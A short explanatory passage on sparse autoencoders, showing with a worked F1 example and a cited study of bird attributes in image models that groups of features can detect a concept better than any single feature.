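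An autoencoder can also represent a concept without having any single feature that covers it. Suppose 100 texts show a concept, and four features each respond to a different 25 of them and to nothing else. Each feature has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40, but a detector that fires when any of the four is active has an F1 of 1. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) found a similar pattern in image models. For labelled attributes of birds, such as the colour of their underparts, groups of features consistently had a better F1 than the best single feature in all four types of autoencoder tested. Grouping didn't help with purple underparts, which appear in so few of the photographs that the autoencoder probably never learned a feature for them.
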